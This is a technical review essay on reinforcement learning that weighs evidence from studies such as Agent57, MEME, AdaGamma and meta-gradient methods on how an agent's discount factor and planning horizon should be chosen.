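The right-hand side is an update with the higher γₑ, but with a rescaled reward and learning rate and one extra term at the end. That term pulls v(S) towards zero, exactly as a penalty on the square of the value estimate would. Such penalties, called regularisers, are a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise. An agent with a low γ therefore learns in the same way as one with a high γ and a penalty on large value estimates.

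The penalty applies only when the agent updates a state, so it has the least effect on states the agent has rarely visited, where the estimates are usually worst. In line with this, Amit and colleagues found in small artificial problems that lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

They also tested TD3, a widely used algorithm for controlling simulated robots, with at most 200,000 steps of experience. They trained 20 agents at each γ and scored each final policy by its undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. A γ of around 0.99 was best at 200,000 steps. With less experience, lower values generally did better, and they give the example of 0.8, a horizon of 5 steps, on a four-legged robot called Ant. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because agents trained with shorter horizons did better even though the scoring counted late rewards in full. However,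 the results varied widely between robots, and 200,000 steps is very little compared with the billions in the football experiments.

Value estimates can also be wrong because the value function is too simple to represent the true values, and more data won't remove this error. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, estimated the value of a Tetris position from standard features of the board. The score counts every completed line equally, whenever it comes, so the natural γ is 1. At γ = 1 their program completed about 4,000 lines a game. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88 it completed just over 20,000, although its horizon was only six to eight pieces.

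Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into an error from discounting too heavily and an error from the imperfect value function. Under a plausible assumption about the value function, the standard limit on the second error grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. In one of their examples, the task has a discount factor of 0.9, but the sum of the limits on the two errors is lowest when the agent uses about 0.8. They also show that the standard limit can overstate the true error a thousandfold when γ is 0.999, so this limit can't fully explain the result in Tetris.

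They therefore offer a second explanation, which is that most moves earn nothing, because completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, while the value function makes errors at every move. Lowering γ then removes more error than reward. This suggests that a low γ is most useful where rewards are fairly rare, which is surprising because rare rewards seem to require a long horizon.

### Maps of performance during training

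Several studies have varied γ together with other settings to find where agents perform best. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative because it repeats the comparison over several phases of training. The study covered 128 combinations of γ, the learning rate and one other setting, with γ from 0.8 to 0.9999 and five random seeds per combination. At the end of each phase, the researchers picked one strong agent, and all the combinations started the next phase from a copy of it. The scores were undiscounted.

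The three algorithms they tested gave three different pictures:

- **DQN**, an early deep learning agent for Atari, had to balance a pole on a cart. In the last phase its best γ was about 0.984, a horizon of 62 steps, and γ mattered far more than the learning rate. The standard versions of this task end after 200 or 500 steps.
- **SAC**, which controlled a one-legged hopping robot, did best with γ at about 0.984 or higher in every phase.
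- **PPO**, which controlled a two-legged walking robot, had a single region of good settings, and this region moved from phase to phase.

The DQN result fits the view well. The SAC result is harder to reconcile with it, because the best range stayed the same as the agent improved, when it should have moved up if the reasoning about estimation error is right. SAC may have learned the values well enough from the start, or the four phases, 500,000 steps in all, may have been too short to show a change.

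The locations of these peaks are approximate. In the last phase, at least 60% of the combinations for each algorithm, and 80% for PPO, gave scores in more than one cluster, so identical settings could work well with one seed and badly with another. Five seeds can't average this out. The problem is worse for an outer loop that compares single agents, because an agent with a poor γ can easily beat one with a good γ by luck.

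*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studied agents that switch abruptly from one policy to another during training. It compared γ at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with 14 or 15 seeds for each combination of settings. Agents adopted a first policy early at every γ, but a later one took longer to appear when γ was higher, and sometimes never appeared. Some agents skipped that policy and went straight to the next, so its absence did not always mean that learning had stalled. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if a longer horizon needs more training, and it appears even between horizons of 33 and 100 steps.

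Tang and Choromanski (2020), in *Online Hyper-parameter Tuning in Off-policy Learning via Evolutionary Strategies*, used an outer loop to adjust γ for TD3. They trained several copies of an agent with slightly different settings and let them share their experience. The outer loop then moved the average setting towards those of the copies with the highest returns. Tuning the learning rates this way brought large gains on some tasks, but Tang and Choromanski report no significant gain from tuning γ.

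They give no scores for those runs and don't say where γ ended up, so the result has several possible explanations. TD3 agents normally use 0.99, which Amit and colleagues found to be about right at 200,000 steps, so there may have been little left to gain. The score may also depend only weakly on γ over a wide range, or the outer loop may have been too noisy to find a better value. Each explanation makes it unlikely that a longer horizon would bring a large, easily found improvement, but none shows that 0.99 is the limit.

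### What happens when the learner changes

The main reply to this view is that the limit comes from the learner, not the task. If so, changing the learning algorithm should change the best γ for the same game, and there is some evidence that it does.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) added a temporal consistency loss to the training objective of a DeepMind Atari agent, which allowed it to train stably at γ = 0.999, a horizon of 1,000 steps, instead of 0.99. The agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. In the sweep by Xu and colleagues, IMPALA did worst at this same value. Pohlen and colleagues also gave their agent human demonstrations and rescaled its value estimates, so its scores can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone. But they do show clearly that a horizon of this length is not in itself too long for Atari.

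The TD3 experiments support the same conclusion. Amit and colleagues also trained agents at γ = 0.999 with an ordinary penalty on the weights of the value network. The penalty helped less than lowering γ in some tasks, but it helped more in others, especially when experience was scarce. Where the penalty works, it protects the agent against overfitting without shortening its horizon. An outer loop that adjusts both γ and the penalty might then leave γ high, much as the evolved rewards in Capture the Flag may have made a higher γ unnecessary.

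But a better learner doesn't always have a longer horizon. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) begins with an experiment on a chain of 50 states with rewards only at its two ends. The agent learned the task at any γ when it stored a separate value for every state, but failed below some threshold of γ when neighbouring states shared parts of their estimates, as they do in a neural network.

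Van Seijen and colleagues attribute this to a low γ making the differences in value between good and bad actions very unequal across states. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 is worth 0.64 from two steps away and about 0.00001 from fifty. An approximate value function that keeps its average error small will get the large differences right and lose the tiny ones. Multiplying every reward by 100, which enlarges all the differences by the same factor, changed little. The researchers therefore had the agent learn the logarithm of its values, which makes the differences more even, and low discount factors then worked on the chain.

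They applied the same change to DQN on Atari and compared values of γ from 0.84 to 0.99 on six games. The best γ was 0.99 for ordinary DQN and 0.96 for the logarithmic version, so the best horizon fell from 100 steps to 25. Ordinary DQN had done best with the longer horizon because of a weakness in how it learns. The fall may have been larger, since 0.99 was the highest value they tried and ordinary DQN might have done better above it.

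This seems to conflict with Petrik and Scherrer's suggestion that a low γ suits tasks with rare rewards, but "rare" covers very different delays. A Tetris player completes a line every few pieces, so a horizon of six to eight pieces usually contains a reward. An agent in the middle of the chain is about 25 steps from the nearest reward. A low γ can therefore reduce the error in Tetris but discount the chain's reward to almost nothing.

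The reply therefore changes the view more than it refutes it. An outer loop chooses γ for the learner it is given, and a very long horizon did hurt IMPALA at 200 million frames. But the reply rules out treating 0.995, or any other value, as the right γ for Atari, because the best γ should usually rise with more data and may move either way with a new algorithm.

A lower γ can lead to a higher undiscounted score even without estimation error. Van Seijen and colleagues also describe a small task in which the agent has 12 steps to collect a large reward and a small one. An agent with a high γ goes for the large reward first, by a route too long to collect both in time. An agent with a low γ takes the small one on the way and collects both. Each agent follows the best possible policy for its γ, so estimation error plays no part in the result.

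## The view that the best horizon varies with the game, the stage and the state

An outer loop adjusts γ to improve the score, which need not rise or fall steadily as γ increases. On this view, selection fits γ to the problem and the stage of learning, so it lengthens the horizon in some runs and shortens it in others.

A small problem from Samiei and colleagues shows how this can happen even when the agent learns perfectly. At a fork, the left branch gives 10 points immediately. The right branch gives nothing on the first step, 50 points on the second and −50 on the third. Left is the better choice because its undiscounted total is 10, against 0 for right. But the discounted value of going right is 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so an agent in that range goes right. An agent with a very low γ goes left because it gives the 50 points little weight,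 and one with a high γ goes left because it also counts the loss. An outer loop that started at γ = 0.3 would probably leave the range by lowering γ, and one that started at 0.7 would probably leave it by raising γ, although both would be selecting on the same score.

If the view is right, one outer loop with one set of options should arrive at different horizons in different games, and those horizons should change as the agent learns. A γ that changes within an episode should also perform better than the best single value. The football experiments weakly support the view, since γ rose for the scoring reward and fell for the reward for running towards the ball.

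### How Agent57 picks a horizon

Agent57 is a good test of this view because it applied the same outer loop to all 57 Atari games. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built it from two earlier DeepMind agents, R2D2 and Never Give Up (NGU). R2D2 learns from stored experience using a network with a short-term memory. NGU adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points.

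The agent learns from the game's reward plus the novelty reward multiplied by an exploration weight, β. The designers fixed a list of 32 pairs of β and γ. The first pair has β = 0 and γ = 0.9999, a horizon of 10,000 steps or 11 minutes. Over the first eight pairs, γ falls to 0.997 (333 steps, or 22 seconds) while β stays close to zero. Over the other 24, γ falls further to 0.99 (100 steps, or 7 seconds) and β rises to 0.3. The designers gave the exploratory pairs short horizons because novelty rewards are frequent and game points are often rare.

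One value function serves all 32 pairs, with the number of the pair as an extra input. It consists of two networks of the same design, one for game points and one for novelty, and the agent adds their estimates using the pair's β. Training then works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, a bandit controller picks one of the 32 pairs. Each of the 256 actors, which play separate copies of the game, has its own bandit.
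2. The actor plays the whole episode using the value estimates for that pair, with some random moves, and stores the experience in a shared memory.
3. A central learner draws on this memory and updates the estimates for the pair that produced the experience.
4. When the episode ends, the bandit records the undiscounted game score, without the novelty reward.

On half of its picks, the bandit chooses a pair at random. Otherwise it takes the pair with the highest value of

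average score + 1/√N

where N is the number of times it has picked that pair lately. The second term favours pairs that the bandit has seldom tried. Both terms cover only the last 160 episodes, a sliding window that lets the bandit forget scores from a time when the agent played worse.

An actor makes half of its 160 picks at random. These random picks give each pair only two or three episodes, so the actor's estimate for a pair it rarely picks otherwise is very noisy. A separate evaluator, which measures the agent's final performance, uses a window of 3,600 episodes and picks at random only 1% of the time. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report the evaluator's choices, which should be more reliable.

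The bandit also affects how well each pair learns, because a pair that scores well early gets more episodes and therefore more training. A pair with a long horizon may need a lot of training before it scores at all. The random picks and the shared network limit this effect but don't remove it. Agent57 therefore favours pairs that learn quickly as well as pairs that end up playing well.

### What Agent57 chose

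The bandit's choices differed between games, as the view predicts. In Skiing, it settled on a high γ as soon as the agent began to learn. In Hero, it generally chose a low γ and a high exploration weight throughout training. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, it began with a low γ and more exploration, then moved to a higher γ and less exploration.

Skiing is the clearest case for a long horizon. The player skis downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The whole reward comes at the end and depends on that time, so an agent with a short horizon has almost no reason to steer through the early gates.

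Learning with a long horizon was still slow. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion, about 41 years of continuous play, to do so on Skiing, the last of the 57. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the noisier returns that come with a high γ. The bandit found a suitable horizon early, but the agent needed most of the training to learn with it.

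They also trained R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999. They write that it beat the human score on Skiing, although the average they list is −4,596, slightly below the human −4,337. Across the full set of games, this setting made training very unstable and lowered final scores, though the same agent got perfect scores in Pong and Surround. No single value suited every game, which is the main reason for letting an outer loop choose γ.

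These results are weaker evidence about γ than they look, because the list pairs higher values of γ with lower exploration weights. The lower weight alone may explain why the bandit moved from exploratory pairs to a higher γ in Gravitar. An agent that already knows a game well gains little from seeking novelty, so the same shift could occur even if γ had no effect on the score.

The bandit's preference for a low γ in Hero has the same problem. R2D2, which has no novelty reward, scored about 40,000 in the game. NGU scored about 72,000 and Agent57 about 115,000, although Agent57's scores varied a lot between runs. Exploration seems to matter in Hero, and on this list a high exploration weight was available only with a low γ. The "low" end of the list is also 0.99, the usual hand-set value, so the bandit could not choose a horizon shorter than 100 steps.

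γ did not go from high to low in any of the six games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had expected this, since they thought exploratory, short-horizon pairs would make more progress early and the others later. Six games are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, but they suggest that the best horizon differs between games and, where it changes at all, tends to lengthen during training. This is compatible with the view that selection lengthens horizons, at least within a training run.

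### A bandit that chooses only the discount factor

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also added a bandit to R2D2, where it chooses only γ because the agent has no novelty reward. They compared this agent with a version of R2D2 that has the same learning rule but a fixed γ. In the table, the median is of human-normalised scores, and the capped mean counts any score above the human level as 100%.

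| | R2D2, fixed γ | R2D2, bandit chooses γ | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above human | 52 | 54 | 57 |
| Capped mean | 94.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Median | 1,458% | 2,358% | 1,933% |
| Skiing (human −4,337) | −14,576 | −3,851 | −4,203 |
| Solaris (human 12,327) | 6,567 | 67,306 | 44,200 |
| James Bond (human 303) | 32,926 | 158,142 | 135,785 |

The gain looks small on the capped mean because R2D2 already beat the human player on most games, but the median rose by more than half, to above Agent57's. The choice of γ brought two more games, Skiing and Solaris, above the human score, as one would expect, since both involve long delays between actions and rewards. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye are still below the human score, and the main difficulty in those games is exploration.

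In James Bond, R2D2 learned to clear the game when γ was fixed. With the bandit, which chose very high discount factors, it learned instead to delay the end of the game and collect far more points. Exploration did not change, so it does not explain the longer horizon. James Bond is also one of the four games in which Agent57 moved to a higher γ, so that shift was probably due at least partly to γ itself.

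The gain on Solaris is harder to attribute to γ. R2D2 with a fixed γ scored 52,501 on the game when it trained its network on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80, which helps the network learn what to remember. If the agent with the bandit also used the longer sequences, they may explain much of its gain, so a game that seems to need a high γ may mainly need a longer memory.

The bandit agent also learned values for several discount factors at once and gathered experience with all of them. This variety might have helped even if the bandit had chosen badly. A control that picked γ at random from the same list would show how much of the gain came from the bandit's choices.

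### MEME's shorter horizons

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes MEME, a later DeepMind agent that passed the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. The largest gain was on Skiing, which MEME learned 721 times faster.

Like Agent57, MEME uses a bandit to choose between pairs, but its list has 16 pairs, with γ from 0.97 to 0.9997. The horizons run from 33 to 3,333 steps, or from 2 seconds to 3.7 minutes. Both ends of the range are a third of what they were in Agent57. The horizons are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 36% longer than the next shorter one.

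MEME reached the human score on Skiing without a horizon of 10,000 steps. Its shorter range of horizons also fits the argument that less data favours a shorter horizon, since Kapturowski and colleagues trained it for 1 billion frames instead of 90 billion. But they chose this range themselves. They also changed much else, including the network and how it updates its value estimates, so the speed-up can't be credited to the shorter horizons.

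MEME also makes the bandit's comparison fairer by using each piece of experience to train all 16 pairs, with extra weight on the pair that produced it. A pair that the bandit rarely picks can therefore keep improving. MEME uses one central bandit instead of one per actor, so each choice is based on more episodes. Kapturowski and colleagues found that the bandit's own settings made little difference.

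In both agents, the bandit can only choose from the designers' list of γ values. If it settles on the highest value, a still higher one might have been better, and if it settles on the lowest, a still lower one might have been. Its choices are most informative when they fall between the two ends.

### A discount factor for each state

Agent57 and MEME keep γ fixed within an episode, whereas *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets it change at every step. A small network takes the current state and produces a discount factor γ(s), usually between 0.9 and 0.999. The agent learns from the target R + γ(s)v(s′), where s′ is the next state.

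The weight of a later reward is now the product of the discount factors along the way. If the agent passes through ten states with a discount factor of 0.999 and one with 0.9, the weight is 0.89, and most of the reduction comes from the single low value. The agent can therefore look far ahead from one part of a task and only a short way from another. On Ant, the four-legged robot task, γ(s) varied with the robot's speed and the height of its body.

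AdaGamma learns γ(s) from an error calculated during ordinary training, without an outer loop that selects it by the agent's score. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether agents benefit from a horizon that varies by state, but not about which discount factors selection by score would produce.

The obvious way to train γ(s) is to reduce the squared prediction error:

(R + γ(s)v(s′) − v(s))²

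The discount γ(s) multiplies the estimate of future reward, so lowering it makes the target depend less on that estimate. The error can then shrink even if the network has learned nothing about when the future matters. Wang and colleagues call the result a collapse, in which γ settles at nearly the same value in every state.

They demonstrated this on a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals and avoid hazards. They trained for 300,000 steps with five random seeds and measured γ(s) on a fixed set of 2,048 states. With the squared error as the objective and additional penalties to discourage extreme values, the mean γ was 0.911, a horizon of 11 steps, and its standard deviation across states was only 0.0014. Without the penalties, γ fell to the permitted minimum of 0.9 in every state.

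The prediction error therefore favours a low γ however well the agent plays, just as scoring each agent by its own discounted return would favour a high one. A trend in γ is evidence about the best horizon only if the objective has no such bias.

AdaGamma avoids the collapse with what Wang and colleagues call a return-consistency objective. It trains γ(s) to make R + γ(s)v(s′) match a separate estimate G, which consists of five steps of real rewards followed by a value estimate. G uses a reference discount factor that γ(s) can't change directly. The best match is

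γ(s) = (G − R)/v(s′)

If the reward is 1 and the next state's value is 50, γ(s) moves towards 0.98 when G is 50 and towards 0.96 when G is 49. Pushing γ(s) to its minimum would usually worsen the match with G. In the same test, the mean of γ(s) rose to 0.971, a horizon of 34 steps, and the standard deviation rose to 0.022. The return rose only from 26.4 to 27.2, so the collapse had done little harm on this task.

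In this formula, γ(s) may correct errors in the value estimates more than it measures how far ahead the agent needs to look from each state. If the value function were exactly right for the reference discount factor, G would on average equal R plus the reference discount factor times v(s′), so the best γ(s) would be the reference value in every state. Differences in γ(s) between states must therefore come largely from errors in the value estimates.

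### Whether a varying discount factor beats the best fixed one

Wang and colleagues tested AdaGamma with SAC and PPO against a range of fixed discount factors. The table gives average scores for two simulated robots, Ant and the two-legged Humanoid.

| γ | Effective horizon | Humanoid, SAC | Ant, SAC | Ant, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 724 | 1,223 | 750 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 3,280 | 3,237 | 823 |
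| 0.97 | 33 steps | 6,185 | 3,602 | 893 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 6,346 | 3,761 | 995 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 5,371 | 3,101 | 990 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 5,576 | 918 | 1,034 |
| AdaGamma | varies | 6,908 | 4,130 | 1,172 |

AdaGamma had the highest average in every column. On Humanoid, its average was 29% higher than with the usual γ of 0.99, but only 9% higher than with the best fixed value in the table. On Ant with SAC, its lead over the best fixed values was much smaller than the variation between runs.

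Wang and colleagues also fixed γ at the average AdaGamma had learned, and the agents did worse than with AdaGamma. They conclude that the gain comes from varying γ between states. This is a sensible control, but the scores are noisy. On Humanoid, the average score fell from 6,050 at γ = 0.985 to 5,830 at γ = 0.986, although the horizons are almost the same (67 and 71 steps). That difference is probably due to chance, and AdaGamma's lead of 562 over the best fixed value is only two or three times as large.

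On Ant with PPO, AdaGamma scored higher than an agent with γ fixed at 0.999, but variation in γ between states can't explain the difference. AdaGamma's mean γ was 0.9990, the highest value its network could produce, so γ must have been close to the maximum in almost every state. The difference may be due to chance, or to the lower γ with which AdaGamma starts training.

AdaGamma's average γ also depends heavily on the learning algorithm. On Ant, it was 0.9733 with SAC and 0.9990 with PPO, which correspond to horizons of 37 and 1,000 steps. The SAC value is close to the minimum of 0.97 set for that task. The same contrast appeared when γ was fixed. At 0.999, SAC did badly on Ant, while PPO did slightly better than at 0.99 or below.

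Even with the same algorithm, the average discount factor can vary widely between experiments. On the task with goals and hazards, AdaGamma with SAC had a mean γ of 0.971 in the collapse experiment and 0.9989 in the main one, which trained for longer and let the reference discount factor follow the average of γ(s). The average may have drifted upwards because no outer objective constrained it, so it does not reliably indicate which horizon would score best.

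A simpler rule, which lowers γ in states where two value estimates disagree and raises it where they agree, did nearly as well on Humanoid. It applies the argument about learning limits to one state at a time. SAC scored 6,606 with this rule, higher than with any fixed γ in the table. This suggests that much of the benefit of a varying γ can come from relying less on unreliable estimates.

Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week test on the delivery platform JD Logistics, where an agent chose which coupons to offer about a million users, half with ordinary SAC and half with AdaGamma. Orders per user rose more with AdaGamma, while the overall coupon discount rate was almost the same in both groups. This is useful evidence that the method works outside simulations, though a business result can't show which horizons made the difference.

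### Several horizons at once

Samiei and colleagues instead use an agent that learns ten separate sets of values for the same task, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1. The horizons of the first nine sets double from 2 steps to 512, and the tenth set has no discounting. A component called a gate weights each set according to the state, and the agent acts on the weighted average.

Separate agents were first trained with each γ on tasks in a small grid world. In the foraging task, the agent collects 40 rewards arranged in two clusters. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the clusters were compact and about 32 when the rewards were more spread out. Reducing the number of rewards also favoured a higher γ. The rules of the task and the learning method stayed the same, so the layout of the rewards was enough to change the best horizon.

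The differences between tasks were larger:

| Task | Time limit | Best horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 40 scattered rewards | 5,000 steps | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reach one large reward and avoid lava | 2,500 steps | 32 to 512 steps |
| Reach a large reward before it disappears, then collect small ones | 6,250 steps | 128 steps |

This is some of the clearest support for the view, because the agents stored a separate value for every state and the researchers compared all ten discount factors on the undiscounted score. It also fits the view that limits on learning keep horizons short, since all the best horizons are much shorter than the time limit.

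They then gave the agent with the gate all three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each. It earned between 36 and 40 points per episode across ten random seeds, close to the best results with a single γ. On the first task, the gate put most of its weight on horizons of 32 steps or fewer. On the second, it favoured suitable discount factors in all but two seeds.

The gate was less successful on the third task, settling on one of the three best discount factors in four seeds and giving more weight to worse ones in five. The agent nevertheless reached the large reward in every seed, including some where an agent using only the gate's preferred γ failed. The mixture must therefore have used more than one horizon. The agent was less consistent at collecting the small rewards afterwards, which Samiei and colleagues think may be partly because too little time remained.

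The gate learns by reducing the mixture's prediction error with γ = 1. In a game without randomness, the undiscounted set would have no such error if it had learned its values perfectly, so adding the other sets could not improve the prediction. The gate's use of shorter horizons therefore probably reflects how well each set has learned so far, and the variation between tasks may come largely from how hard long-term values are to learn in each one.

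The researchers also helped the agent adapt to each new task by restarting its exploration and using a learning rate they had chosen for that task. The experiment shows that a gate can find a workable mixture of horizons after a change when given this help, but an agent that had to detect the change itself might adapt much more slowly.

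## The view that agents take their horizon from the outer objective

An outer loop needs an objective for comparing discount factors, and that objective has to weigh later rewards against earlier ones in some way. On this view, the agent's γ moves towards that weighting. A designer who stops setting the agent's horizon by hand still sets it indirectly, by deciding how far ahead the outer objective counts rewards.

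If agents take their horizon from the outer objective, an agent's final γ should depend on the horizon of that objective and very little on the starting γ. A rise in γ during training would mean only that it had started below the outer value. Meta-gradients give the clearest test because their outer objective normally has its own discount factor.

### How a meta-gradient changes the discount factor

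The algorithm that Xu and colleagues published in 2018 has two discount factors. The agent learns under γ, which the algorithm adjusts. The outer objective uses a reference value, γ′ (gamma prime), which the researchers choose in advance and keep fixed. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent uses a stretch of experience τ to update its weights from θ to θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, γ), where f is the ordinary learning rule.
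2. The algorithm scores the new weights on a separate stretch of experience, τ′. The score J′(τ′, θ′, γ′) measures how well the new policy does at earning rewards discounted at γ′.
3. The algorithm calculates how a slightly different γ in step 1 would have changed that score: dJ′/dγ = (∂J′/∂θ′) × (dθ′/dγ).
4. It moves γ a little in the direction that raises the score.

Step 2 needs separate experience because a γ that only helped the agent fit chance events in the first stretch would still score well on that stretch. This requires no extra play because the algorithm also swaps the two stretches, using each in turn to train the agent while the other provides the score.

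The formula in step 3 multiplies two lists of numbers, each with one entry per network weight. One list describes how a higher γ would have shifted the weights, and the other describes which shifts would raise the return under γ′. The formula raises γ if the two lists mostly agree and lowers it if they mostly conflict.

γ affects the update mainly through the return. A reward with weight γᵏ gains weight at a rate of kγᵏ⁻¹ as γ rises, and this rate is highest when k is about equal to the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, for example, a small increase adds the most weight to rewards about 100 steps away. The algorithm therefore mostly tests whether the agent would do better by paying more attention to rewards near the edge of its present horizon.

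A complete derivative would also include the effect of γ on every earlier update. Xu and colleagues allow for this with a running total that gives older updates less weight, but they counted only the latest update in their Atari experiments.

### One update with numbers

The submarine's choice between 1 point now and 3 points after 100 steps can be worked through with a policy that has a single weight θ and waits with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ = 0, so the agent waits half the time. The calculation uses γ = 0.98, γ′ = 0.995, a learning rate of 0.1, and average returns instead of a random sample.

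- **The agent's update.** At γ = 0.98, waiting is worth 0.40 points and the immediate reward is worth 1. The update changes θ by 0.1 × 0.25 × (0.40 − 1) = −0.015, where 0.25 is the slope of the waiting probability at θ = 0. The agent now waits slightly less often.
- **The outer score.** At γ′ = 0.995, waiting is worth 1.82 points. A small increase in θ would therefore raise the outer score at a rate of 0.25 × (1.82 − 1) = 0.20.
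- **The effect of γ on the update.** A higher γ would have made waiting look better, and so would have raised the new θ at a rate of 0.1 × 0.25 × 300 × 0.98⁹⁹ = 1.01.
- **The meta-gradient.** The product of the two rates is about 0.21. It is positive, so the algorithm raises γ.

The algorithm adjusts a number x and sets γ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps γ between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is then 1 + eˣ, so equal changes in x alter a long horizon by nearly equal percentages. Xu and colleagues used an optimiser that changes x by about 0.001 per update when the gradient keeps the same sign. One such update lengthens a horizon of 50 steps by about 0.05 steps, and about 700 in the same direction double it. Training on one Atari game involved roughly 78,000 updates, more than enough for γ to move far from its starting value.

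Nothing in this calculation stops γ at γ′. As long as γ′ is above 0.989, the meta-gradient in the example is positive for every γ, so γ would pass 0.995 and continue towards 1. With γ′ = 0.98, the meta-gradient would be negative for every γ, and γ would fall towards 0. The agent would learn the right answer to this one choice faster with a γ more extreme than γ′ than with γ′ itself.

A real game has many choices with different delays, and an extreme γ that improves some of them will make others worse. This may keep γ moderate, but not necessarily equal to γ′. The derivation therefore supports a weaker version of the view, that γ moves to the value at which the agent's next update most improves the return under γ′.

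### Signal and noise in a chain of states

Xu and colleagues give an example in which the learned discount factors clearly differ from γ′. An agent passes through a chain of ten steps and only has to predict the total reward. It receives a signal reward of 0.1 on odd-numbered steps and a noise reward with mean zero and variance 1 on even-numbered steps. Each state has its own γ, and the outer objective is the squared error in predicting the undiscounted return, so γ′ = 1.

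A state's γ multiplies all the reward the agent receives after reaching that state. During training, γ fell in the states that lead to noise and rose in those that lead to a signal. Xu and colleagues explain that a low γ in a noisy state cuts the return off before the noise enters it.

A reviewer of the paper by Xu and colleagues objected that stopping the count at a noisy state also cuts off every later signal. From the first state the true total is 0.5, but an agent that stops at the first noisy state counts only 0.1.

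The cut can still help with an outer objective that has a long horizon while data are scarce. Always predicting 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. The complete return is right on average, but its five random rewards give it a variance of 5, so an average of n complete returns has an expected squared error of 5/n. That is larger than 0.16 until the agent has gone through the chain about 31 times. This calculation ignores bootstrapping, which the agent also used.

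The example counts against the simple version of the view, because γ′ was 1 throughout and γ still fell in half of the states. It fits the argument about learning limits better.

### Scores on Atari

On the 57 Atari games, Xu and colleagues used one γ for all states and compared agents that adapted it with agents that kept it fixed. They set γ′ to 0.99, IMPALA's usual value, and to 0.995, the best value in their sweep. The table gives median human-normalised scores after 200 million frames.

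| Test episodes | Value of γ or γ′ | Fixed γ | Adaptive γ, fixed γ′ | Adaptive γ and λ, fixed γ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human starts | 0.99 | 144.4% | 233.2% | 221.6% |
| Human starts | 0.995 | 211.9% | 267.9% | 292.9% |
| No-op starts | 0.99 | 191.8% | 280.9% | 242.6% |
| No-op starts | 0.995 | 257.1% | 275.5% | 287.6% |

Adapting γ raised the median in every row. The gain was largest with γ′ = 0.99, the worse reference value, where the adaptive agent did better than agents with any fixed γ in the sweep, including 0.995. If the agent had taken over a horizon of 100 steps from the outer objective, it should have scored about as well as an agent with γ fixed at 0.99.

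The choice of γ′ also mattered less than the choice of a fixed γ. On human starts, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 added 68 points to the median when γ was fixed but 35 when it was adaptive. On no-op starts, the adaptive agent did slightly better with 0.99 than with 0.995. So a designer who uses meta-gradients still has to choose a horizon, but a poor choice seems to lower scores less.

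Xu and colleagues plot how γ changed in each game but don't give its final values in the text, and the median scores can't show whether γ moved towards γ′. The gains have at least three possible explanations: γ may have ended at a better value for each game, it may have followed a useful path during training, or the agent's network may have benefited from receiving γ as an extra input.

The extra input addresses a problem that also arose in DexPBT, where each change in γ temporarily made the value function less accurate. A network that takes γ as an input can learn how values depend on γ, so it doesn't have to start again after each change. When Xu and colleagues removed this input and kept γ′ at 0.995, the median on human starts fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the 211.9% for a fixed γ.

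The reviewer suggested that such a network learns several tasks at once, because it predicts returns over more than one horizon, and that this might explain much of the improvement. The reviewer also wanted a comparison with the best fixed γ for each game, since a γ that adapts to each game has an obvious advantage over one value for all 57. The researchers supplied further results on both questions, and the reviewer then recommended accepting the paper.

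### The self-tuning actor-critic

Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, report the values γ took during training. They extended IMPALA so that meta-gradients tuned γ, λ, the weights of the different parts of the learning objective, and a setting that corrects for slightly outdated experience. Their full agent, STACX, has three policies that share most of one network. The main policy chooses all the actions. The two auxiliary policies are trained only to help the shared part of the network learn useful features.

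Each policy had its own value function and its own discount factor γ, which started at 0.99. The outer objective had a discount factor of 0.995 and scored only the main policy. The main policy's γ converged to 0.995, doubling its horizon from 100 steps to 200. The auxiliary policies' discount factors often changed during training and reached lower values. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with one run of James Bond and report that the same trends appeared in other games.

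The main policy's γ is the most direct evidence for the view, but it may depend heavily on one detail of the outer objective. That objective includes both the quality of the policy and the main value function's error in predicting returns discounted at 0.995. The agent trains this value function under its own γ, so the predictions match those returns best when γ is also 0.995.

For example, suppose an agent receives a steady reward of 1 point per step. With γ = 0.99, the value function learns a value of 100. The outer objective compares this with a target of about 109.5, which is the sum of 20 steps of real rewards and the value estimate at the end, all discounted at 0.995. A higher γ would raise the estimate and reduce the error. If γ rose above 0.995, the estimate would be too high, and reducing the error would mean lowering γ.

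This would explain why the auxiliary discount factors did not converge to 0.995. Their value functions do not appear in the outer objective and affect it only through the shared part of the network. It would also make the convergence weaker evidence about horizons in general, because the outer objective rewards agreement between the two discount factors whether or not a horizon of 200 steps produces better play. The outer objective in the 2018 Atari experiments had no such error term.

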